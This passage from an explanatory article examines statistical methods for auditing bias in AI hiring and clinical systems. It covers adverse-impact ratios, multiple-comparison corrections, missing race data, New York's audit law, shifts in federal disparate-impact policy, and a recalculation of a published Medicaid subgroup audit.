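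An auditor who wants the statistical power of the whole dataset can measure the gap within each position and then average the gaps. This prevents differences in where people apply from hiding a gap, although gaps in opposite directions still cancel out.

### What the correction removes

For Hispanic applicants, the correction removes 40 of the 46 positions, and chance alone could have produced most of the 46. If two groups are equally likely to be selected for a position, the z-test has a 2.5% chance of finding that a particular one of the groups does significantly worse. Using the group with the highest selection rate among four equally large groups as the reference raises that chance to about 6%. Across roughly 750 positions, chance could produce between about 20 and 50 significant results. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of them, mainly in large positions. The range is similar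 for Black applicants, but the uncorrected tests found 136 positions for them, far more than chance can explain.

Bommasani and colleagues base their main results on the corrected tests, but add that the uncorrected ones may be equally relevant to a regulator, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only employers whose positions show adverse impact. This is a reasonable argument for opening an investigation, but a weaker one for reaching a verdict. If the regulator found the position by searching hundreds, that search still affects how strong the evidence is, even when the case names one employer. Testing the position again on later applicants would avoid the problem.

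The choice of reference also affects the results for intersectional subgroups. pymetrics recommended 53.0% of Black women and 52.0% of Black men, almost the same as for Black applicants overall. But when the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, positions with adverse impact accounted for 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants when they used race alone. The average ratio fell from 0.84 for all Black applicants to 0.80 for the women and 0.81 for the men. Both ratios were lower because the benchmark, the highest group's recommendation rate, rose. Some of that rise may be real, but some comes from taking the highest rate from more and smaller groups.

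### Missing race data and small positions

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their totals too low, because they cannot count affected applicants whose race is unknown, and some positions have too few applicants of known race to test.

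That is probably right for the number of people affected, but missing data can bias an impact ratio in either direction. Suppose a system recommends half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants for a position, and 40% of each group report their race. If 32% of the recommended Black applicants report it and 48% of the rejected ones do, the measured rate for Black applicants is 40%. If white applicants are equally likely to report their race whether or not they are recommended, their measured rate stays at 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.8 even though the true rates are equal. If some employers declined to collect the data, other employers' ratios are unaffected, but nobody has checked the positions at the employers that declined.

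Keeping no records doesn't necessarily protect an employer. Under the guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact if the employer fails to keep the required data and has fewer people from a group in that job than the labour market would suggest.

The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, so 974 of the 1,746 positions have no result for Black applicants. A position can meet this minimum and still have too few applicants for a useful test. If 20 white and 10 Black applicants report their race and the model recommends 12 of the white applicants, the gap is significant only if the model recommends two or fewer of the Black applicants, which is an impact ratio of 0.33 or lower.

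Large positions are therefore more likely to show adverse impact. The 82 positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged at most about 170. The study could establish a gap in 10.6% of positions, but this does not show that the other 89.4% have no gap.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the 30-applicant minimum to EEOC guidance, but the four-fifths provision sets no minimum. When a sample is too small to be reliable, the provision allows agencies to consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. This supports limited pooling. Employers that use different pymetrics models don't meet that description, but the researchers found 42 models that more than one company used. Combining the results for one such model, if the jobs were similar, would be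 easier to defend than combining all 1,746 positions.

### The stages of hiring in Barcelona

An audit can also miss a gap by looking only at the end of the process. Barcelona's public employment agency uses a search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The agency's analysts choose search terms, review profiles and draw up shortlists, and employers decide whom to hire. *Applied and Filtered* examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

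Women's overall share of hires was close to their share of registrants, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The table shows shortlisting rates for mid-salary and full-time jobs, which had the gaps mentioned in the first section, and for other vacancies.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
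| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

A later stage can conceal an earlier gap. Suppose an agency shortlists 120 of 1,000 men and 90 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.75. If employers then hire 15% of the shortlisted men and 20% of the shortlisted women, they hire 18 of each, even though 30 fewer women than men had the chance of an interview. The Barcelona data don't show whether this happened, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions after shortlisting.

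Under American guidelines, agencies might not have investigated such a gap. The guidelines take a "bottom line" approach, in which agencies usually won't act on one stage of a selection process if the whole process for a job has no adverse impact. There are exceptions, such as when a stage helps continue the effects of past discrimination. The same approach limits what the pymetrics results can establish, because Bommasani and colleagues observed recommendations, not final hires.

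The gap for full-time jobs is large enough to take seriously, but the ratio of 0.79 is too close to the 0.8 threshold for the difference between them to matter much. The p-values for both gaps are below 0.001, but they are probably too low, because the tests assume that pairings are independent and one candidate can appear in many pairings.

This matters most for small groups. The agency shortlisted about ten of 285 pairings involving candidates recorded as non-binary or "other", a rate 0.30 times that for men. If the pairings were independent, the interval for this ratio would be 0.16 to 0.54, well below the benchmark. If a few candidates supplied most of the pairings, the interval would be much wider. *Applied and Filtered* sensibly treats the result as indicative.

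### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's 2023 rules call for impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rules set no passing ratio and require no significance test or confidence interval. The law covers only the automated tool, so an audit need not examine how recruiters use the tool's results.

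The 2023 rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the category's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor cut-off, because the ratio's precision depends on the number of people in the category. An auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000 in a dataset of one million applicants, but would have to publish it for a group of ten in a dataset of 500.

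Bommasani and colleagues object that when a vendor supplies data from several employers, the city's worked example appears to merge the data before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics done this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants compared with white applicants and missed all 82 positions with adverse impact. They recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position.

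*Applied and Filtered* cites two studies of employers' published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only about 20 (5%). Of the published audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) examined 116 public audits and judged them incomplete evaluations of bias.

The 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their software, and an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that it doesn't. If the audits included many small groups, we would also expect more low ratios by chance. When two groups of 50 have the same true selection rate of 50%, the measured ratio for a given group falls below 0.8 about 13% of the time. Pooled data, omitted categories and unpublished audits could each help explain why so few low ratios appear.

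### Federal enforcement since 2025

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. It supports disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces these claims to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which Congress later wrote into law. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI in employment decisions.

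In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's rules on validating tests and on affirmative action are unlawful. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that, under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job. If courts adopted the opinion's view and treated the pymetrics games as aptitude tests, a low impact ratio would be far from enough to win a case. The opinion also refers to evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact, but Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether a less discriminatory model was available for any of the positions.

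The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers therefore still have reason to measure adverse impact, even if the federal agency has stopped looking for it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that until Congress passes new laws, civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

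Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Meanwhile, DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex, because the government has extended its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements to June 2029.

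Those applicant records matter more to an auditor than the workforce reports that the EEOC also wants to abolish. In July the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports are useful for seeing who holds which jobs, but they don't include applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them. If employers stopped recording applicants' race and sex, auditors could apply neither the four-fifths rule nor a significance test.

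The Supreme Court may settle part of the legal question when it reviews the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could also affect employment law.

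## Descriptive and confirmatory results

An employer whose audit shows a low impact ratio may reply that the result is only descriptive. Auditors often use this label themselves, as in a published audit of Medicaid patients. The label means that the audit summarises or explores the data without a hypothesis, test and error rate fixed in advance. A confirmatory result comes from a test for which the auditor fixed all of these, along with the groups and the metric, before seeing the data.

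Two audits can report the same gap, interval and p-value when only one is confirmatory. Suppose an auditor compares 40 separate groups with a fixed standard, and every group's true error rate meets it exactly. If the auditor picks the worst-looking group and tests it as though it were the only one, the test will find it significantly worse about 64% of the time. If the auditor had named the group beforehand, the figure would be 2.5%. Readers therefore need to know how the auditor chose the group.

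### Exploration and confirmation

The distinction owes much to the statistician John Tukey, who used "exploratory" where auditors usually say "descriptive". In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) described exploration as an attitude, a flexibility and some graph paper. The analyst looks for patterns in the data, expected or not. A confirmatory study has a single main question, and the researcher settles the design, data collection, monitoring and analysis before the study starts. Tukey called it "madness" to try to replace either kind with the other.

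The anthropologist Hagen (2018), in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, argues that every confirmatory paper should report an exploration of one sample and a test on another. He thinks this might halve the number of papers researchers publish but more than double the number of results that hold up.

Some statisticians doubt that the line between descriptive and confirmatory results is so sharp. Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, argues that a graph and a p-value are both ways of checking a model against data. Gelman's *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022) discusses an article by Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, who argue that unplanned tests can be more compelling than planned ones. Suppose an auditor happens to notice that a system rejects many applicants with hyphenated surnames, and then finds the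 line of code that cuts each name at the hyphen. That is better evidence of a fault than a planned test with a p-value of 0.04. Planning a test fixes its false positive rate, but an auditor can have good reasons to believe an unplanned result.

### The rules for drug trials

FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the American edition of an international guideline for drug applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. It defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled one "in which the hypotheses are stated in advance and evaluated". In an exploratory trial, researchers may choose the hypothesis after seeing data, so the trial adds to the evidence but cannot provide the formal proof that a drug works. One trial can include both kinds of analysis, but only analyses specified in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

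The same rule applies to subgroups. If researchers expect a drug to work differently in older people, they can put that comparison in the protocol, and its result is then confirmatory. Most subgroup analyses are exploratory, and researchers must say so. Regulators are unlikely to accept a claim that a drug is safe or effective based only on exploratory subgroup analyses.

The guideline gives unplanned evidence much more weight when it concerns harm, so it doesn't support an AI company in ignoring a gap just because the analysis was unplanned. A drug can have more side effects than anyone could predict, so the guideline recommends descriptive statistics for most safety data, with confidence intervals where they help. Researchers may use p-values as a "flagging device" for differences that deserve attention. They should allow for the number of comparisons, but missing a real harm is usually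 a greater concern than raising a false alarm. If a drug appears to harm a subgroup, or not to help it, researchers should assess and report this even if they had not planned the analysis.

A subgroup gap in an AI system's errors is more like a side effect than a claimed benefit. Under the drug rules, a company that called such a gap descriptive would have to report and investigate it.

### Aspirin and star signs

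The best-known warning about subgroups comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988), which had a very clear overall result. Among 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo.

According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table of subgroup results. The researchers agreed, provided that its first line compared patients by star sign.

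| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Effect of aspirin on the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher (standard error 13) |
| All others | 654 | 869 | 28% lower (standard error 5) |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower (standard error 4) |

The star-sign result is statistically significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons. A rough calculation from the deaths puts the difference between the first two rows at about three standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.002. There are 66 possible pairs of star signs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises the p-value to about 0.1.

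Readers could reject the star sign result without the correction, because there is no reason for aspirin's effect to depend on star signs. Other subgroup results were more likely to mislead. Aspirin also seemed not to help patients with diabetes or a previous heart attack, and a doctor could easily have believed either result, though these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. For patients with a previous heart attack, the researchers had other evidence that aspirin helped. Among these patients, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another heart attack, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo.

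Auditors should take the warning seriously, but the trial researchers' advice to trust the overall result over the result for any one star sign suits them less well. That advice is sensible when there is no reason for groups to differ. But if a company trained a speech system mostly on one accent, auditors have good reason to expect differences, and the overall average could hide them.

### Reasons for the label

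Auditors give several reasons for calling their results descriptive, and most of them justify less caution than the label implies.

Audit results are usually labelled descriptive because nobody fixed the comparisons in advance. But an auditor who compares women's error rate with men's has hardly searched the data for a gap to report, since those groups were established in discrimination law long ago. The auditor has more freedom in smaller choices, such as where to divide age bands, which decision threshold to use and whom to exclude. An auditor can try all the reasonable combinations. For example, three age divisions, four thresholds and two exclusion rules make 24 versions of the analysis. If the gap is between 7 and 10 points in all 24, the lack of a plan hardly matters, but if it ranges from −1 to 10 points, the result depends on which version the auditor chose.

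Another reason is the number of comparisons, which calls for a correction. An auditor can apply one without a plan by counting every comparison made, but people forget the analyses they tried and abandoned, so the count tends to be too low.

It is better to label each row of an audit's results table as descriptive or confirmatory than to give the whole table one label. Low power is a good reason for caution about a group of 40 people, but not about a group of 4,000 in the same audit. With a single label, readers may discount a well-measured gap because the rows around it are imprecise.

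Auditors also point out that a log is not a designed sample. Wang warns that a confidence interval does not correct the bias in a filtered log. Suppose a system serves 1,000 people in each of two groups and makes 200 errors in each, but the company records an error only when someone complains. If group A complains about half of its errors and group B about a quarter, the log shows error rates of 10% and 5%. The interval for the gap is about 2.7 to 7.3 points, which excludes the true gap of zero. A log without such a filter can still be better than a designed sample, because it contains the people the system served. The auditor therefore needs to find out how cases get into the log.

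Finally, most audits do not identify the cause of a gap, but this has little to do with whether the auditor planned the test. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Design does not isolate a cause | Design isolates the effect of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Planned test | A preregistered comparison of error rates in a log | A preregistered test that changes only the name in each prompt |
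| Unplanned finding | A gap that an auditor notices in a log | A gap that an auditor notices while browsing name-swapped prompts |

A company may also have to act before anyone knows what caused a gap. If a medical model misses far more disease in one group than in others, a hospital can have doctors check that group's results while engineers look for the cause.

### When the log includes everyone

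A company that records every decision has taken no sample, so it doesn't need confidence intervals to answer questions about the past. Suppose the women and men in the earlier example, with 24 errors in one group of 200 people and 18 in another, were the system's only customers last year. The difference of six errors then has no sampling error, and the company needs no interval to decide whom to compensate.

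An interval is useful for estimating how the system treats people like last year's customers in general. It depends on what Wang calls a "sampling story", usually that those customers are like random draws from a long stream of similar people. The interval calculated earlier, −3 to 9 points, is for the gap in that stream. The gap among next year's 200 women and 200 men will also vary by chance, so predicting it requires a wider range, about −5.5 to 11.5 points. Neither range accounts for a software update or a change in who uses the system.

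Sometimes the log is complete but the auditor has checked only part of it. Suppose a system served 1,000 people from one group and the auditor established the true outcomes for a random 800, finding errors in 12%. As an estimate of the long-run error rate, this has a standard error of 1.15 points. As an estimate of last year's rate, it is more precise, because only 200 outcomes are unknown. The auditor multiplies the standard error by

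√(1 − n/N)

where n is the number checked and N the number in the log. The result is 0.51 points. An auditor should therefore say whether a "descriptive" gap refers to the people in the log or to the system's future users.

### Guessed group labels

Many companies don't record race, so auditors estimate it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method in the United States, uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups.

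Wrong guesses about group membership often make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system's true error rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and that within each true group the rate is the same for people with right and wrong labels. If 20% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 10% of those labelled B really belong to A, the measured rates are 18% and 11%, a gap of 7 points. With 10,000 people under each label, the interval for that gap is about 6 to 8 points, which excludes the true gap of 10.

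Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out how large such a bias can be when auditors use the probabilities as weights. For a false negative rate, it depends on how wrong the probabilities are among the positive cases that the system missed and among those that it caught. If ε and ε′ are the average errors in these two sets, the bias is

((1 − W) × F × ε − W × (1 − F) × ε′)/s

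where W is the group's weighted false negative rate, F is the rate for everyone and s is the group's true share of positive cases. Suppose W is 25%, F is 20% and s is 10%. If the probabilities are one percentage point too low among missed cases and correct on average among the others, the bias is −1.5 points, so the group's true rate is 26.5%. If they are one point too low in both sets, the errors largely cancel and the bias is only 0.5 points.

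The auditor can't observe ε or ε′ without knowing people's true groups. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a plausible range for each, bootstrapping the corrected rate at the ends of those ranges, and reporting the lowest and highest limits. In most of their simulations, with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error was larger than the bias. But the guesses are much better for some groups than for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the surname method scores 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest American groups and only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

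The researchers tested their method on a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare. When they assumed that errors in guessing race were unrelated to the model's own errors, some differences in false positive rates remained even with poor guesses. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and that the average probabilities were off by a fifth, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. The researchers consider unrelated errors more plausible for osteoporosis. This assumption would be harder to defend for a lending model that uses addresses, because the method also uses addresses to guess race.

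Missing labels can also bias a gap, as in the pymetrics data, and a larger log with the same pattern of refusals won't remove that bias.

### Outcomes seen only for people selected

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. When an AI system is used for such decisions, an auditor can measure how many of the people it selected turned out well, but not how many good applicants it rejected.

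The auditor can still work out limits. Suppose a lender's model considers 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 800 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 720 |
| Rejected | 400 | 200 |
| Good applicants rejected, if no rejected applicant would have repaid | 0% | 0% |
| The same, if half would have repaid | 27% | 12% |
| The same, if 90% would have repaid | 40% | 20% |
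| The same, if all would have repaid | 43% | 22% |

The repayment rate among approved applicants is 90% in both groups, so an audit of loans alone would show no gap. Without any assumption about rejected applicants, the model could be rejecting from 0% to 43% of good applicants in group A and from 0% to 22% in group B. But if between 50% and 90% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the model rejects at least 27% of good applicants in group A and at most 20% in group B. The conclusion that the model rejects a larger share of good applicants in group A depends on this assumption, which readers can judge for themselves.

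The lender could get better evidence by approving 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 400 it would have rejected in group A, but this would be expensive. If 70 repaid, the lender would have made 30 bad loans and could estimate that it rejects about 34% of good applicants in the group, with an interval of roughly 31% to 37%.

### When the label becomes an excuse

The main criticism of the descriptive label is that a company can use it to put off dealing with a large gap indefinitely, by saying that the result needs confirmation and then never testing it again. One test of good faith is whether the company also applies the label to favorable results. If a 12-point gap is "only descriptive", so is the lack of a gap elsewhere in the same table, and the company can't advertise that as proof of fairness.

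An unconfirmed gap can justify precautions. Suppose a model misses 10 of 40 sick patients in one group and 30 of 200 in another. The gap is ten percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 24. The hospital could have a doctor review the model's negative results for the first group for three months. The reviews would catch patients the model missed if the gap is real, and would lose only some of the doctor's time if it is due to chance. Either way, they would provide outcomes for a larger test. Withdrawing the model permanently or fining its maker would need stronger evidence.

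Critics also object to audits that print p-values under a descriptive heading. A reader who sees 0.003 beside one group and 0.40 beside another is likely to conclude, despite the heading, that the first gap is proven and the second group has no gap. Intervals make this misreading less common but don't prevent it, so the auditor should also report the number of comparisons made and the planned follow-up for each flagged group, such as a review of 200 more cases.

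A company can also mislead through its choice of what to describe. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. A fairness hacker changes the groups or the metric until the result looks fair. In the COMPAS counts, positive predictive value was slightly better for Black defendants than for white defendants and the overall error rate was slightly worse, but the false positive rate was almost twice as high. A vendor could mislead readers by publishing only one of the first two comparisons, even though both are accurate.

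Chance makes it easier for a company to find a metric that appears to show no gap. Suppose a system has real gaps on five metrics, and the test for each has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the tests are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss the gap, and the company can publish only that result. Corrections for multiple testing don't prevent this, because they are designed to limit false positives.

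Fixing the metric in advance helps only if the metric is a good one, since a vendor could preregister whichever metric makes its product look best. *KAISEN* suggests choosing the metric based on how people use the score and how each kind of error affects patients. For a sepsis alarm, it prioritizes missed cases, because delay can kill. For a score that predicts death in intensive care, it prioritizes the accuracy of the stated probabilities, because doctors use them to allocate care and advise families.

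### Making a result confirmatory

An auditor who wants a confirmatory result should take these steps:

1. Name the groups, the reference group and the smallest group size worth testing.
2. Choose one main metric according to the harm an error does.
3. Set a tolerance, an error rate and any correction for multiple tests.
4. Decide which cases to include, how to treat missing labels and when to stop collecting data.
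5. File the plan with someone outside the company before anyone compares the groups.
6. Run the test, report the result whatever it is, and list unplanned analyses separately.

A plan might state the hypothesis that the model's false negative rate is more than three percentage points higher for patients over 80 than for patients aged 40 to 80. It would also specify a one-sided test at the 5% level on everyone diagnosed between January and June.

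For the fourth step, an auditor can borrow blind review from drug trials. Statisticians in a trial inspect the data and settle exclusions before they know who received which treatment, and an auditor can do the same with the group labels hidden. The FDA guideline also calls for a formal record of when the researchers finished the plan and when they unblinded the data. These dates matter even more in an audit. If a company has watched its error rates on a dashboard for a year, a plan to test last year's log proves little, and a plan to test cases that have not yet arrived is much more convincing.

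A plan can also stop an auditor from claiming too much. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care. He tested 158 prespecified subgroups on held-out data, looking for those in which the models disagreed and many patients died. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but he did not classify them as high priority because there were too few of them to meet the full rule. He had also required both models to perform within 0.02 of the best candidate on the usual 0-to-1 scale. One fell short by 0.049, so he dropped a stronger interpretation of the results.

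An auditor who doesn't know which groups to name can instead split the sample, finding groups in one part of the data and testing them on the other. Cherian and Candès suggest this for very large searches. All of a person's records should go into the same part, because otherwise the second part isn't independent of the first.

Splitting the data can reduce power. With 40 groups, a Bonferroni correction on the full data gives 80% power to detect a gap of 4.1 standard errors. If the auditor uses half the data to choose three groups and the other half to test them, the required gap is 3.2 standard errors, but each standard error is √2 times as large. The gap must therefore be 4.6 of the original standard errors, and the affected group must also be among the three chosen. With 2,592 subgroups, the correction requires a gap of 5.1 standard errors, so splitting can detect smaller gaps. Splitting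 is most useful when a computer has searched too many possible groups to count.

Splitting a log doesn't remove faults that affect all of it, such as biased labels. If the company logs only complaints, both halves will show the same false gap. Repeating the test at another hospital or with a different source of labels is a stronger check. The auditor should plan for a smaller gap than the one that prompted the test, because the largest gap found in a search is usually an overestimate.

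### Subgroups found by an algorithm

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used sample splitting to audit a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The researchers trained the model on 178,684 images. They then used a clustering algorithm on 22,263 others to find groups of images that looked alike and received similar scores from the model. They assigned 22,281 test images to the 15 groups and tested each group against all the other test images, with a Bonferroni correction.

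Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the algorithm's 15 groups and ranged from 61% to 92%. When the researchers instead grouped the data by recorded characteristics such as sex, race and type of image, it differed in 8 of 17 groups. One of the algorithm's groups consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47% overall.

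The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the algorithm used the model's own scores to form the groups. The group with 61% accuracy consists mainly of images that the model scored as positive, so it is bound to have few missed cases and many false alarms, whatever the patients are like. Testing on new images rules out chance but can't remove this effect. The tests also treat images as independent, although one patient can have several, so some of the p-values may be too low.

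The researchers couldn't explain the gap for every group and don't claim to have found the causes. They still recommend sending patients from poorly served groups to a specialist and monitoring those groups separately. This is a reasonable response to a confirmed gap whose cause is unknown, provided that specialists have time for the extra cases.

### One planned endpoint

*KAISEN* instead separates descriptive from confirmatory results by metric. It uses computer-generated patients, so it provides evidence about audit methods but not about real disparities. The researchers simulated 16 medical prediction tasks and compared groups by 15 attributes, including income, race, age and housing.

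The audit had one endpoint chosen in advance, the equalized-odds gap. For any two groups, this is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and the audit takes the largest value among all pairs. A permutation test shuffled group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrected for the 240 combinations of task and attribute. The audit reports differences in ranking ability and calibration descriptively. The table shows some of the results for the planned endpoint.

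| Attribute | Average gap, in points | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 51 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | Not tested |

A larger gap didn't always come with stronger evidence. Race had five groups, the smallest with about nine positive cases, while food security had two larger groups.

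The researchers don't treat the result for age as evidence of fairness, because they calculated that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more between age groups. That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The audit found a significant gap by disability in all 16 tasks, even though the average gap was about 10 points, below the calculated minimum of 17. The formula uses the size of the smallest group for both groups in a comparison, which understates the power. But the researchers' caution about age is still justified, since an 11-point gap could easily go undetected among so few positive cases.

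The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, but its smallest group had about three positive cases, so the gap could be mostly noise. The researchers had planned to report such combinations without testing them, and they don't claim them as findings. Testing them would have required a minimum group size, which they had not set in advance. An auditor who expects the worst harm in intersectional subgroups should set that minimum in the plan and collect enough cases to reach it.

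## A published Medicaid audit recalculated

Waymark is an American company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those on low incomes. Its staff decide whom to contact, whether to phone, text or visit, and when to refer someone to a specialist service. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system called HACO to recommend these steps. It also compares patients' outcomes by age, sex and race, in enough detail for a reader to check the comparisons with a calculator.

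### The system and its subgroup table

HACO learns from a log of 2,772,392 past decisions about 168,126 patients. A first model estimates the probability that a patient will soon have an adverse event, meaning an unplanned emergency visit or hospital admission. The researchers then set a risk threshold of about 3.8%, so that roughly 90% of cases in a separate part of the data fall below it. HACO treats anything above the threshold as unsafe. A second model learns from the remaining decisions which of nine actions to recommend.

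Adverse events followed 1.82% of all decisions and 1.15% of those below the threshold. The difference shows that the first model can sort cases by risk, but not that HACO prevents hospital visits. The 12% of decisions above the threshold account for about 44% of the events, and the patients involved still need care.

Each episode in the subgroup table is a sequence of decisions about one patient, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Adverse events count as negative rewards, so returns closer to zero are better. If each event counts as −1, which fits the totals in the table, an average return of −0.1844 means about 184 adverse events per 1,000 episodes.

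| Group | Records | Mean return | 95% interval | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 (reference) | 154,451 | −0.1882 | −0.1903 to −0.1864 | 0.958 |
| 35–49 | 60,011 | −0.1898 | −0.1927 to −0.1866 | 0.348 |
| 50–64 | 43,385 | −0.1889 | −0.1926 to −0.1854 | 0.756 |
| 65 and over | 8,612 | −0.1957 | −0.2039 to −0.1873 | 0.086 |
| Female (reference) | 95,832 | −0.1844 | −0.1862 to −0.1824 | 0.980 |
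| Male | 72,294 | −0.1948 | −0.1971 to −0.1925 | under 0.001 |
| Black | 51,925 | −0.1503 | −0.1535 to −0.1469 | under 0.001 |
| White | 91,546 | −0.1765 | −0.1789 to −0.1739 | under 0.001 |
| Asian | 12,843 | −0.1987 | −0.2058 to −0.1921 | under 0.001 |
| Hispanic | 17,046 | −0.2055 | −0.2117 to −0.1991 | under 0.001 |
| Other (reference) | 93,105 | −0.2183 | −0.2211 to −0.2157 | 0.988 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resampled episodes. The p-values come from tests that compare each group with the largest group for the same attribute. Basu and colleagues call these tests "descriptive (auditing), not confirmatory".

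### Two similar gaps with different verdicts

The table gives an interval for each group but none for the gaps. Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues (2014) explain how to calculate one in *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates*. Dividing the width of a group's 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, which is 0.00097 for women and 0.00117 for men. Because the two groups contain different people, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.00152.

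| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Recalculated p | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–49 against under 35 | −0.0016 | −0.0052 to 0.0020 | 0.39 | 0.348 |
| 50–64 against under 35 | −0.0007 | −0.0048 to 0.0034 | 0.74 | 0.756 |
| 65 and over against under 35 | −0.0075 | −0.0160 to 0.0010 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| Men against women | −0.0104 | −0.0134 to −0.0074 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Men had about 10 more adverse events per 1,000 episodes than women, and people over 65 had about 7 or 8 more than people under 35. The gaps are similar in size, but only the first is statistically significant, mainly because the table has just 8,612 records for people over 65. If it had as many records for them as it has for men, the same age gap would have a p-value of about 0.00002.

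The age comparison is unresolved. The interval for the over-65s includes zero, but also a gap of 16 events per 1,000, which is larger than any value in the interval for men. The audit had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an age gap as large as the one between men and women.

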